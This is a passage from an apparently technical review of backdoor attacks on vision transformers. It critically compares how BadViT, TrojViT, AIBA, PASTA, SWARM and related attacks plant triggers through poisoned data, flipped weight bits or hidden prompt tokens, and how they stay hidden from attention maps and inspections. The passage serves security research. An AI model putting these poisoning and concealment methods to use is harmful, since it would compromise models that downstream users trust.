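Liu and colleagues attribute this to the strength of BadViT's trigger, but the content of the optimised pattern probably matters as well. In their measurements on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the BadNets and BadViT triggers changed the picture by almost the same amount (42.15 and 42.05 on their scale), but the average ASR was 14.27% for BadNets and 100% for BadViT.

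Training with the trigger in more than one patch can help a faint trigger work in other patches. When Liu and colleagues alternated between two patches away from the corners, the average rose by about 10 points from 79.76%, but with two opposite corners it was only 68.82%. Their PASTA attack builds on this result. A defender who finds the trigger in the same patch of every poisoned image therefore cannot assume that a ViT will respond to it only there.

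### Unequal training conditions

Research on adversarial examples shows how such comparisons can mislead. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) found that earlier studies of robustness against adversarial attacks had compared Transformers and CNNs of different sizes, trained by different methods. CNNs trained with the Transformers' recipe could be just as robust. None of the backdoor comparisons above matches size, pre-training data and training recipe all at once. Doan and colleagues matched the pre-training data, but their models vary widely in size and in accuracy on clean images.

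Using the same fine-tuning settings for both architectures does not solve the problem either, because a learning rate that suits one network can be too low for another. Yuan and colleagues used a low rate for a single epoch, and a second experiment suggests how much this matters. With the white square in 2% of the training images, the attack on DeiT-T reached an ASR of 94.19%. At 1%, still about 13,000 images, the ASR was only 0.02%. Yuan and colleagues do not report the same test on a ResNet, so the CNNs might have had a similar cut-off.

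In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), BadNets also failed at 1% poisoning on a tiny and a small ViT, and the researchers raised the rate to 10% to get a working attack. The training settings, and perhaps the size of the model, seem a likelier cause of these failures than a general resistance in ViTs to BadNets at low poisoning rates. Subramanya and colleagues reached 69.6% on ViT-Base with only 600 images, using ten epochs and a learning rate a hundred times that of Yuan and colleagues.

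The model used to generate a trigger can also bias the comparison. *IU* (2026) presents an almost invisible trigger generated with the help of a pre-trained CNN. At the same poisoning rates, it worked less well on a ViT than on CNNs, though it still reached 75.4% on the ViT with 0.62% of the data poisoned. The researchers conclude that differences in how the two architectures represent images limit the trigger's transfer. Testing whether ViTs are harder to attack in this way would require generating a trigger on a ViT and trying it on both architectures. Triggers optimised on a ViT's attention could likewise bias the comparison in the other direction.

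*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tested backdoor attacks on image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel instead of the whole picture. The attacks worked about as well on Swin-T, a ViT that restricts attention to local windows, as on conventional segmentation models. ViT-B and DeiT-S, which use global attention, learned small local triggers less reliably. The paper suggests that interactions among all the tokens can weaken the signal from a small trigger. This complicates the usual explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that global attention makes ViTs more sensitive to a local trigger.

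Both could be right if global attention helps a trigger only after the trigger has attracted attention. In the attention maps of Yuan and colleagues, a white square that filled a patch drew much more attention to that patch, while a misaligned square and the blended image had little effect. The misaligned square still reached an ASR above 91% on both DeiTs, so a local trigger can work well on a ViT without visibly drawing attention.

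## Experiments with patch-level attacks

The first patch-level attacks tried to draw as much of the ViT's attention as possible to the trigger, although a small trigger can work without visibly drawing attention. In BadViT, Yuan and colleagues optimise a single patch to do this and plant the backdoor by poisoning data. In TrojViT, Zheng and colleagues put the trigger in one or more selected patches and change a few of the model's stored weights. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 are instead designed to keep both the image and the model's attention looking normal.

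All of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor in their own models and count how often the attack succeeds. A high ASR shows that the attack is feasible for someone with the access the researchers had. It does not show how common such attacks are or how easily a real attacker could get that access.

### BadViT: a patch that captures attention

Yuan and colleagues create the trigger by filling one patch with random noise and using the trained ViT to adjust the noise until the patch receives as much attention as possible, whatever the rest of the image shows. They then paste the patch into part of the training set, relabel those images as the target class and fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.

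Let $t$ be the trigger and $m_k$ a mask that equals 1 inside patch $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The triggered picture is

$$T(x) = (1-m_k)\odot x + m_k\odot t$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the trigger replaces everything in patch $k$. Now let $a^{l}_{j\to k}$ be the attention weight that patch $j$ gives to patch $k$ in layer $l$. Averaging over all $N$ patches gives the attention that patch $k$ receives in that layer, and the trigger should make the total over all $L$ layers as large as possible:

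$$A^{l}_{k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a^{l}_{j\to k}, \qquad \max_{t}\ \sum_{l=1}^{L} A^{l}_{k}\big(T(x)\big)$$

The optimisation uses the logarithm of each layer's attention to the trigger, which gives the most weight to layers where that attention is still low. It runs over many training images to produce a universal trigger, a single pattern that works on any image.

This objective does not include the target class, so the optimised patch attracts attention without being tied to any class. The model learns to connect the patch with the target class only from the poisoned labels. Yuan and colleagues confirmed this by showing the trigger to six models without a backdoor, which chose the target class, "bullfrog", for at most 0.02% of the pictures.

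After one epoch of fine-tuning with 10% of the images poisoned, the ASR was 100% on all six models (three sizes of DeiT and three of LeViT). Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points on the smallest DeiT, fell by 0.5 and 0.7 points on the other two, and fell by 1.2 to 1.5 points on the LeViTs. The trigger was in the top left corner, which usually receives little attention, so its success did not depend on a favourable position. A trigger covering only a 4×4-pixel square in the middle of the patch, or 16 of the image's 50,176 pixels, still reached an ASR of 99.87% on the smallest DeiT.

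Longer training made the backdoor easier to notice. Over ten epochs the ASR stayed at about 100%, but the clean accuracy of the three DeiTs ended 4.4 to 7.3 points below that of the original models. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the target class. Their attacker supplies only data, so the near-perfect clean accuracy after one epoch depends partly on how long the victim chooses to train.

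### How many images BadViT needs

The attack needs far fewer poisoned images than the 10% used in the main experiment. On DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT, Yuan and colleagues compared the optimised patch with a plain white one in the same position. The table converts their poisoning rates into numbers of images, based on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | ASR, optimised patch (%) | ASR, white patch (%) |
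|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 128,000 | 100.00 | 96.29 |
| 4% | 51,200 | 100.00 | 95.64 |
| 3% | 38,400 | 100.00 | 95.34 |
| 2% | 25,600 | 100.00 | 94.19 |
| 1% | 12,800 | 100.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.2% | 2,560 | 95.25 | 0.02 |

With 1% of the images poisoned, the white patch failed completely, while the optimised patch succeeded every time. With 0.2% poisoned, the optimised patch still succeeded about 95% of the time.

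Even at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the target class changes noticeably because all the poisoned images carry the same label. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,280 training images each, so a 0.2% rate means relabelling about 2,560 images from other classes. If they were all labelled "bullfrog", that class would triple in size and two-thirds of its images would be mislabelled. At the 10% rate, 99% would be. The attack is therefore feasible at 0.2% only if nobody counts the images in each class or looks through the target class.

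The training settings may partly explain the white patch's failure, since the BadNets patch that Liu and colleagues planted in an ImageNet ViT nearly always worked in its original position. However, that model's clean accuracy was 70.23%, compared with 77.34% for the clean model and 77.99% for one attacked with BadViT. Optimising the patch seems to let the model learn the trigger from fewer examples and with less loss of clean accuracy.

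It is harder to say whether attention is the reason, because an optimised patch differs from a white one in texture and colour as well as in the attention it attracts. Optimised noise is also rarer than white areas in ordinary photographs, which alone could make it easier to learn. Comparing the optimised patch with random, unoptimised noise would help to separate these explanations, but Yuan and colleagues used only the white patch for comparison in this test.

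### Fainter triggers and correct labels

The basic BadViT trigger looks like a small mosaic, which a person could easily notice. Yuan and colleagues made fainter versions by limiting the size of the pattern during optimisation and blending it lightly into the picture instead of pasting it over the patch. For one set of triggers, they limited the largest change to any single value. The strictest limit, 4/255 on their normalised scale, gave an ASR of 98.05% on DeiT-T, while looser limits of 32/255 and 64/255 gave 99.96% and 100%. For a second set, they limited the overall size of the change, and the ASR ranged from 99.06% to 100%. These results are for a poisoning rate of 10%, so it remains open whether a faint trigger would also work with 2,560 images.

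Yuan and colleagues also tested each backdoored model with triggers other than its own. A model trained on the faintest trigger in the first set responded to the two stronger ones 96.36% and 99.70% of the time, but models trained on the stronger triggers almost never responded to the faintest one (0.26% and 0.14%). An attacker could therefore poison the data with a faint pattern, which is harder to find, and later use a more visible one to make success more likely. Chen and colleagues had done the same with blended triggers on CNNs. The approach worked poorly with the original mosaic, to which the model trained on the faintest trigger responded only 10.85% of the time. Each version was optimised separately, so the mosaic is probably a different pattern rather than a stronger copy of the faint one.

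In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues reused only the trigger from ImageNet on three smaller tasks, which were telling cats from dogs and classifying images in CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two datasets with ten everyday classes each. For each task, they gave DeiT-T a new classification head and poisoned the new training data, so the experiment does not test whether an existing backdoor survives fine-tuning. With changed labels and 10% poisoning, the ASR was 100% on all three tasks.

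A clean-label version of the attack left the labels unchanged and put the trigger only in pictures that already belonged to the target class. At a rate of 10%, it reached 99.96% on cats and dogs, 95.71% on CIFAR-10 and 96.39% on STL-10.

The 10% must refer to the target class, not the whole dataset, because Yuan and colleagues raised the rate to 100%. A clean-label attack poisons only pictures in the target class, which make up just a tenth of a ten-class dataset. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 10% therefore means 500 of the 5,000 pictures in the target class, or 1% of the training set. At 100%, accuracy on cats and dogs fell to 48.39%, as one would expect if the model could no longer recognise clean pictures of one of the two classes.

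These results are much better than those of Turner and colleagues, who found that a simple trigger in correctly labelled pictures mostly failed. The models and training differ, but attention is a plausible explanation. If the trigger takes most of the attention, less information about the object reaches the classifier, and the trigger becomes easier to learn than the object. On STL-10, however, the attack left clean accuracy at 90.67%, about eight points lower than with changed labels.

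### TrojViT: a few altered weights

Zheng and colleagues assume the attacker has the trained model and a few hundred test images, but no training data. The attack first chooses patches for the trigger, then optimises the pattern in them, and finally changes as few weights as possible.

To choose the patches, it ranks them by salience, which measures how much a small change in a patch would affect the model's score for the target class $y^*$. With $x_{i,j}$ for pixel $j$ of patch $i$, the salience of the patch is

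$$G_i = \sum_{j}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(f(x),\,y^*)}{\partial x_{i,j}}\right|$$

The highest-scoring patches form the set $S$, and each receives a piece of the trigger. BadViT instead uses a fixed patch that the attacker picks in advance.

The pattern in these patches has two goals. It should attract attention, as in BadViT, but it should also push the model towards the target class. One loss combines them:

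$$\mathcal{L}(f(T(x)),\,y^*)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{l}\log\sum_{h,\,i}\sum_{k\in S} a^{l,h}_{i\to k}$$

The first term is small when the model predicts $y^*$. The second rewards attention to the chosen patches, summed over the heads $h$ and tokens $i$ of each layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. When a change that attracts more attention would also make the target class less likely, the method removes the part of the attention term's gradient that conflicts with the first term.

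The last step plants the backdoor by adjusting a small group of weights in the last attention layer and the classification layer, leaving the rest of the model untouched. It adjusts them to minimise the usual sum of clean and backdoor losses. After each round, it drops from the group the weights that have barely changed, since they contribute little. A higher threshold leaves fewer weights to alter.

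The table shows what each step added on DeiT-Small with ImageNet. The unmodified model had a clean accuracy of 79.47%.

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Weights changed | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in one connected area | 74.96 | 94.69 | 384 | 1,650 |
| Trigger in selected patches, target-class loss only | 77.49 | 96.84 | 384 | 1,650 |
| With the attention loss added | 79.23 | 99.98 | 384 | 1,650 |
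| With fewer weights | 79.19 | 99.96 | 213 | 880 |
| With the fewest weights tested | 79.12 | 99.64 | 84 | 345 |

The last row shows the best-known result. Flipping 345 bits across 84 of the model's 22 million weights sent 99.64% of triggered images to the target class and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.35 points. The attention loss raised the ASR by about three points and recovered 1.7 points of clean accuracy. Perhaps a trigger that stands out more inside the model needs less disruptive weight changes.

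The attack also worked on other models. Zheng and colleagues tested five ViTs, including Swin, on ImageNet and reached attack success rates between 98.72% and 99.96% by flipping 542 to 1,250 bits. No model lost more than 0.7 points of clean accuracy.

The trigger behind the 345-bit result is fairly large, however, filling nine patches, or 4.59% of the picture. A one-patch trigger still reached 99.20%, but that test changed the full starting group of 384 weights and left clean accuracy at 78.61%. The smallest trigger and the fewest flipped bits come from different experiments, so these results don't show that an attacker could have both.

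Part of TrojViT's success also comes from the trigger alone. Before any bits were flipped, a nine-patch trigger sent 31.23% of images to the target class on DeiT-Small, and a four-patch trigger sent 38.98% there on DeiT-Tiny. By this measure, TrojViT is partly an adversarial attack, because it exploits a weakness in the unmodified model. Restoring DeiT-Small's original weights would still leave nearly a third of triggered images misclassified. On the three larger models, the trigger alone worked only 6% to 7% of the time, so the altered weights account for nearly all of the effect.

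Zheng and colleagues propose using RowHammer to flip the bits, and they assume that an attacker can direct its memory faults at exactly the right bits while the model is running. Their experiments measure how a ViT behaves once the weights have changed, and they do not report causing the faults on real hardware. The attack requires 345 flips, but the experiments do not show whether a particular machine would allow all of them. The count matters because each additional bit is another fault that the attacker has to get right.

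### From capturing attention to looking normal

A trigger that captures attention is also easy to find. BadViT and TrojViT triggers tend to stand out on an attention map, which shows how much attention each patch of an image receives. Some defences rely on this sign.

In 2025, Wang, Wang and Jing, in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, presented an attack called AIBA that puts the trigger where the model is already looking. For each picture, they combine the attention of all the layers to estimate how much the [CLS] token draws on each patch. They select the 24 patches with the highest values, about 12% of the image, and add the same faint patch-sized pattern $\phi$ to each:

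$$T(x) = x + M(x)\cdot\phi$$

The mask $M(x)$ marks the selected patches. It depends on the image, so the trigger's position usually varies. No colour value changes by more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of the full range. Wang and colleagues optimise the pattern only to produce the target class, with no term for attention.

Such a faint trigger is hard to learn because a triggered picture is almost identical to the clean one, and training the model to treat them differently can harm its accuracy on clean pictures. AIBA therefore optimises the trigger and the model together. For each small batch of images, it first adjusts the trigger to suit the current model, then adjusts the model to suit the new trigger. The attacker needs full control of training to do this, whereas BadViT's attacker only supplies images.

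On DeiT-Base with ImageNet, AIBA reached an ASR of 99.97%, and clean accuracy fell from 81.80% to 81.54%. Wang and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the attention map, on a scale where zero means no change. AIBA scored 0.078, compared with 0.399 for TrojViT and 0.417 for BadViT. They used one of BadViT's faint versions, so a trigger that is hard to see can still greatly disturb the model's attention.

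WaNet, the older attack that warps the whole image, changed attention least on this measure, scoring only 0.011, although it was designed without any regard for attention. It was less effective, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.84%, and AIBA disturbed attention less on two other measures. Much of the disturbance that AIBA avoids seems to come from deliberately attracting attention, and an attacker can avoid it by not doing so.

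AIBA's choice of 24 patches also seems to be more than necessary. With four patches, the ASR was already 99.76% and the change in attention was smaller, at 0.047. The other 20 patches added 0.21 percentage points to the ASR.

(The comparison with TrojViT may not be an independent test. The ASR of 98.98% and clean accuracy of 81.22% that Wang and colleagues list for it are identical to the figures that Zheng and colleagues published for DeiT-Base. Liu and colleagues provide better confirmation from a second group: in their tests on ViT-Base with ImageNet, TrojViT reached 99.68% and BadViT 99.85%.)

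### PASTA: a faint trigger that works in any patch

An attacker using AIBA has to work out where the model's attention is concentrated in a new image before placing the trigger. PASTA, by Liu and colleagues, removes this step. Its trigger is a faint pattern in a single patch, and the attacker can put it in any patch at test time.

PASTA builds on the trigger radiating effect, the tendency of a trigger learned in one patch to work in others too. For each poisoned training image, it places the trigger in one of nine patches chosen at random, which are the centre of the image, the middle of each quarter and the four corners. Triggers learned in corners spread poorly, so each corner has a 1 in 24 chance of being chosen, compared with 1 in 6 for each of the other five patches.

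PASTA then adds two penalties to the usual objective. The attention penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$, is the average distance between the attention maps of a picture with and without the trigger. The visual penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$, is the average distance between the pictures themselves. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $t$ for the trigger, the two linked problems are

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}, \qquad \min_{t}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}}$$

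where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ are the clean and backdoor losses, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the penalties. The model's attention depends on both the trigger and the weights. If the attacker finished one before starting the other, the trigger would fit the attention of a model that no longer exists. PASTA therefore alternates between the two in short steps, much as AIBA does, and it too requires control of the whole training process.

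The ASR averaged 99.13% across all patch positions and four datasets. ImageNet had the lowest average, at 97.70%. The next table compares the attacks on ViT-Base with ImageNet, where the clean model scored 77.34%. The last two columns give the distance between clean and triggered images, and between their attention maps.

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR, standard test (%) | ASR, average over all patches (%) | Change in picture | Change in attention |
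|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 70.23 | 99.93 | 1.17 | 39.35 | 2.69 |
| BadViT | 77.99 | 99.85 | 99.83 | 208.59 | 8.89 |
| TrojViT | 79.01 | 99.68 | not tested | 300.44 | 6.21 |
| PASTA | 73.38 | 99.56 | 97.70 | 2.31 | 0.37 |

BadViT's trigger also works in any patch, and slightly more reliably than PASTA's. Liu and colleagues contrast PASTA's 99.13% with an average of 45.42% for three earlier attacks, but that average combines BadViT, which exceeded 99.8% on every dataset, with two attacks that did much worse. PASTA's advance is that its trigger works in any patch while changing the picture about 90 times less than BadViT's. This comparison somewhat favours PASTA, because it uses the visible version of BadViT. These experiments did not test whether BadViT's faint triggers also work away from the patch where the model learned them.

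PASTA also lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet by 3.96 points (the paper's text gives a maximum loss of 2.96, which does not match its table), whereas the models attacked with BadViT and TrojViT were slightly more accurate than the clean one. A user who compared the accuracy of a downloaded PASTA model with the published figure for the same architecture might well notice the difference. On the three smaller datasets, the loss was less than one point, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose a little.

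If the trigger is hidden too well, the attack fails. Liu and colleagues varied the strength of the two penalties on a small ViT trained on ten ImageNet classes. The ASR was 99.72% with the weakest penalties and 10.80%, about chance level, with the strongest. The penalties must therefore be strong enough to hide the trigger but weak enough for the model to learn it.

PASTA complicates BadViT's idea that a patch-level backdoor succeeds by capturing attention. Its trigger occupies one patch, barely changes the attention map and still works nearly every time. Liu and colleagues write that it remains unclear how the model picks it up. One possible explanation is that a token's effect on the attention output depends on its value as well as its attention weight. A model trained on the trigger could learn to give it a distinctive value, or to react strongly to a small trace of it, without giving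 it extra weight. This explanation is untested, but it would fit the difference in access between the attacks. BadViT leaves training unchanged, so its trigger has to be easy to learn in ordinary training, whereas AIBA and PASTA can train the model to respond to a trigger that would otherwise be hard to learn.

### Poisoning without a conspicuous patch

Two attacks from 2024 also avoid an obvious patch but leave training to the victim.

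*MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a clean-label attack in which the attacker only supplies data. The attacker optimises a trigger on their own ViT so that triggered images produce attention similar to that of the target class and the area around the trigger strongly influences the prediction. They split the trigger into eight faint versions and, as in the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, craft correctly labelled images that resemble triggered ones only in the model's internal representation. On four small datasets, about 96% of triggered images from one chosen class were classified as the target class, compared with 42–52% for a random trigger. The success rate fell to 79–92% when the victim used a ViT other than the default, DeiT. The amount of poisoning is hard to judge, because Gong and colleagues define the rate as a share of all training images and test up to 10%,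 but a single class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100. Either the rate refers to a smaller set, or the attacker adds many extra images.

*Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) spreads the trigger over much of the image, so it is a patch-level attack only in a loose sense. The attack selects the pixels where the loss is most sensitive to the model's attention and applies erosion, which replaces each pixel's colour values with the lowest ones nearby. It then blends the result with the original picture, adds a small constant signal and changes the label. The ASR ranged from 95.13% to 99.85% across three models and three datasets. However, the paper's own tests cast doubt on the role of attention. With erosion alone, choosing pixels at random worked better than choosing them by attention (78.01% against 70.29%), and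 it still did with the constant signal added (91.57% against 89.26%). Attention-based selection did better only when the original picture was also blended in (94.78% against 90.49%). Adding the constant signal to erosion raised the ASR by 14 to 19 points, more than the choice of pixels changed it in any version.

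## Experiments with token-level attacks

SWARM, the only token-level attack in *Safety at Scale*, does not change the ViT's pre-trained weights, whereas patch-level attacks all change the stored weights through poisoned training or flipped bits. SWARM's backdoor depends on one extra token, which the attacker can attach to the model or remove.

### Adapting a frozen model with added tokens

SWARM relies on prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen ViT by training a few added tokens. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, proposed it so that users would not have to store a full copy of the model for every new task. Besides the prompts, it trains only a new classification head. Each prompt is a vector of adjustable numbers, the same for every picture, and the other tokens can take in information from it through self-attention. With $c_0$ for the [CLS] token, $E_0$ for the patch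 tokens and $P$ for the prompts, the first layer receives

$$[c_0,\ P,\ E_0]$$

The prompts join the sequence after the model adds its position embeddings, so their place in the sequence makes no difference. Fifty prompts for ViT-Base contain 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers, about 0.04% of the model's parameters. A stronger version adds new prompts at every layer, and it beat full fine-tuning on 20 of the 24 tasks Jia and colleagues tried. SWARM builds on the simpler version.

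### How SWARM trains the switch

In SWARM, the dishonest provider trains the customer's prompts, the switch token $S$ and the faint noise pattern $\delta$ that serves as the trigger. The model should classify every picture correctly unless the switch is present and the picture contains the trigger, in which case it should output the target class $y^*$.

Yang and colleagues use three losses to get this behaviour. Below, $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss with the listed tokens attached, $F$ is the model's internal representation of a picture just before the classification head, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images:

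$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(P,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(P,x,y)+\ell(P,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(S,\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(P,S,x,y)+\ell(P,S,x+\delta,y^*)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|F(P,x)-F(P,S,x)\big\|_2$$

The clean loss controls how the model behaves when the switch is off. Its second term is unusual for a backdoor attack because it trains the ordinary prompts to ignore the attacker's trigger.

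The backdoor loss applies when the switch is on. It updates only the switch and the noise while the ordinary prompts stay fixed, so it cannot undo their earlier training.

The distillation loss keeps the representation of a clean picture almost the same whether or not the switch is attached. Without this loss, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the switch on was 69.75%, compared with 76.36% for the full method. A customer might notice a drop like that when the provider turned the backdoor on.

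Each training step first updates the prompts and the noise using the clean loss, then updates the switch and the noise using the other two losses. The noise therefore has to take effect only when the switch is on. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with fixed random noise, the ASR on CIFAR-100 was still 86.72%, but clean accuracy with the switch on fell to 28.21%.

Without the separate switch token, the same prompts have to produce both the correct label and the target label for a triggered image. In this setup, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 36.64%, and the ASR was only 66.38%. Using more than one switch token brought no improvement.

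### Results on small tasks

The experiments use VTAB-1k, a collection of small classification tasks involving ordinary photographs, satellite images and object counting. Each task has 1,000 labelled images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. Yang and colleagues report results for 17 tasks, using 50 ordinary prompts and a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. The trigger changes no pixel value by more than 4, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

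The SWARM paper compares its attack with four older ones, adapted so that only the prompts could change. One of these, ISSBA, hides a slightly different pattern in each picture. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks.

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.48 | – |
| BadNets | 52.55 | 88.53 |
| Blended image | 51.78 | 84.76 |
| WaNet | 47.61 | 58.74 |
| ISSBA | 55.21 | 96.32 |
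| SWARM, switch on | 59.95 | 97.90 |

SWARM's ASR was above 95% on all 17 tasks. With the switch on, clean accuracy fell by less than two points, or rose, on 11 of them. The largest loss was 4.76 points, on a task about judging distances.

This comparison somewhat favours SWARM. The older attacks poisoned 20% of the images (160 per task), whereas SWARM trains on equal numbers of clean and triggered images and also optimises its trigger. TUAP is a fairer comparison because it optimises its trigger too, though it has no switch. It averaged an ASR of 92.39% and a clean accuracy of 57.27%, which reduces SWARM's lead to 5.5 points in ASR and 2.7 points in clean accuracy.

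The results for the older attacks also show that 50 prompts can hold an ordinary backdoor without any switch, although with BadNets, clean accuracy fell by about nine points.

### Why an inspection with the switch off finds nothing

When the switch is off, it takes no part in the computation, leaving the original ViT with 50 prompts that the provider has trained to classify triggered pictures correctly. Even an inspector who had the exact trigger would see little effect from it, because average accuracy with the switch off was 61.50% on clean pictures and 60.82% on triggered ones.

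In a separate test of whether half of the combination could set off the backdoor, the trigger alone apparently produced the target class for 11.87% of pictures. This is close to chance. Because several of the tasks have only a few classes, random guessing would name the target class about 10% of the time on average if all classes were equally common.

The one exception was KITTI, a driving dataset, where the trigger lowered accuracy from 69.20% to 62.59% with the switch off. The test set has only 711 pictures, so the drop amounts to about 47 of them. An inspector would need the trigger to notice this drop.

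Yang and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations. Triggered images lay among clean images of the same class when the switch was off, but formed a separate cluster when it was on. Detectors that look for a trigger's effects therefore have something to detect only while the switch is attached.

The researchers base their claim that SWARM is hard to detect on tests with the switch off, but they measured the attack with the switch on. A detector that does no better than chance in these tests may not have missed anything, because the backdoor was absent. The tests do not show how well the same detectors would work on live traffic during an attack. Yang and colleagues reply that customers cannot afford to run detectors often, so a brief activation would rarely coincide with a check. That is plausible for some customers, but it is an assumption about how they behave.

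### Does "token-level" describe the attack?

*Safety at Scale* says that token-level attacks "target the tokenization layer", but SWARM leaves that layer unchanged and uses pixel noise as its trigger. An attack on tokenisation would have to change the matrix $E$ or how the model splits the image into patches.

The label fits even less well for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that has no sequence of tokens for a switch to join. On CIFAR-100 the attack still reached an ASR of 96.64% on ConvNeXt, almost the same as on the ViT (96.96%) and Swin (97.66%). Jia and colleagues had the same problem when they tried their method on CNNs, and solved it by putting a border of learnable pixels around the image. Yang and colleagues take their prompt settings from that work, so their "switch token" for ConvNeXt was probably a set of pixels too.

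In *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish prompts made of pixels from prompts inserted inside the network, and note that researchers often mix up the names of the two methods. "Prompt-level" would be a better name for SWARM's category, since the attack depends on a small learned addition to a frozen model and can apparently use either kind of prompt. It would also avoid confusion with attacks such as *BadToken* (2025), which tampers with the text tokens that a multimodal language model outputs.

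### Backdoors in other visual prompts

*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) predates SWARM and would belong in a prompt-level category. The attack hid a backdoor in a pixel prompt, a 30-pixel-wide border around the image, while the model itself stayed clean. With 5% of the training images poisoned and a single target class, the ASR was at least 99.5% on four models and three datasets.

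However, the backdoor was less effective when the trigger was far from the border. On CIFAR-10, a trigger that overlapped the border worked every time, but the ASR fell to 17.76% at a distance of 54 pixels. Optimising the trigger's pattern raised the ASR for a trigger in the centre to 61.56% on a ResNet-50 and above 92% on the other three models. A token prompt should be less sensitive to distance, because it has no position in the image and every patch token can attend to it directly. SWARM doesn't test this, since its trigger covers the whole image.

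In *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker instead publishes a backdoored model, and the victim then learns a pixel prompt for it from clean data. The backdoor should work only when both the victim's prompt and the trigger are present.

The attacker cannot know the victim's prompt in advance, so they learn a substitute on similar data. They then fine-tune the model so that it classifies triggered images as the target class when this prompt is used. Clean images from the victim's task and ordinary ImageNet images keep their correct labels during fine-tuning. The attacker then repeats the prompt learning and the fine-tuning.

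On a ResNet-50, the ASR was between 96.92% and 99.19% on three tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to about 72%, which a careful user might notice. On the victim's task, however, the backdoored model was much better than the clean one, so few users would complain. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.58% to 91.04%, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on that kind of data.

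The ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 97.64% when the attacker prepared the model with STL-10, a different set of everyday pictures. With photographs of faces, the ASR fell to 79.26% and the model's clean accuracy was only 11.50%, too low for the model to be useful. The attacker therefore needs a reasonable idea of the victim's task.

The evidence that the trigger does nothing without a prompt is a little shaky. In the CIFAR-10 version of the attack, triggered ImageNet pictures were classified as the target class only 0.10% of the time, the rate expected by chance among 1,000 classes. But the paper also reports that the backdoored ResNet-50 has an error rate of 24.16% on these pictures, identical to the clean model's. This is hard to reconcile with the backdoored model's error rate of about 28% on ImageNet pictures without the trigger.

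Checking a *BadBone* model before learning a prompt is much like checking SWARM with the switch off, but the *BadBone* victim can check again after learning the prompt, when they have the complete system. Yang, Wen and colleagues tested only convolutional models, and Huang, Zhao and colleagues mostly did the same, so neither paper shows that these pixel-prompt attacks would work equally well on a ViT.

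More recent work concerns dynamic prompts, which a small network generates separately for each image. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (2026) presents a backdoor for systems that use them. It argues that BadViT and TrojViT badly damage accuracy on benign tasks, especially those with fine-grained classes, because they overwrite the ViT's weights. TrojViT's loss of only 0.35 points on ImageNet does not fit that description, although accuracy on other tasks could suffer more.

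### Models that learn from example images

Some ViTs can switch tasks through in-context learning, which requires no prompt training. The user gives the model an example, such as a noisy photograph and its cleaned-up version, together with a new noisy photograph and a blank space. The model infers the task from the example and fills in the blank.

Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024), in *Context is the Key*, planted backdoors in a large ViT of this kind by retraining it on data in which the new picture carried a green square and the correct output was replaced with a plain green image. The attacker has full access to the model and then shares it online. The example works a little like SWARM's switch, since the same trigger can be harmless with one example and damaging with another. Unlike in SWARM, the user chooses the example, and the backdoor is in the model's weights.

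The usual ASR does not apply, because the model outputs a picture instead of a class. Abad, Picek and colleagues measure how much the trigger lowers output quality and suggest counting a drop of more than 30% as a success. They based this threshold on a test in which they blended photographs with green. When image quality had fallen about 30%, a classifier's accuracy on them had dropped from 72.63% to roughly 50%.

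The first attack was meant to affect only one chosen task. When that task was segmentation (labelling the regions of a picture), the trigger reduced the score from 0.49 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. It also severely reduced scores on several other tasks, including one the model had not been trained on, where the score fell from 0.73 to 0.02. By the paper's own threshold, this backdoor was not specific to its task.

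The version for brightening dark photographs was more selective. It lowered a standard measure of image quality by 42% on its own task and left segmentation unchanged. It needed only 121 poisoned examples, which is 0.06% of the model's pre-training data but a quarter of the data for that task, so an inspector who checked each task separately would be much more likely to find them.

The second attack was meant to affect every task, so the researchers poisoned two tasks one after the other. When one of the two was segmentation, the damage spread to all the tasks they tested. Poisoning segmentation first and then the task of removing rain from photographs worked better than the reverse order.

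## Experiments with multi-trigger attacks

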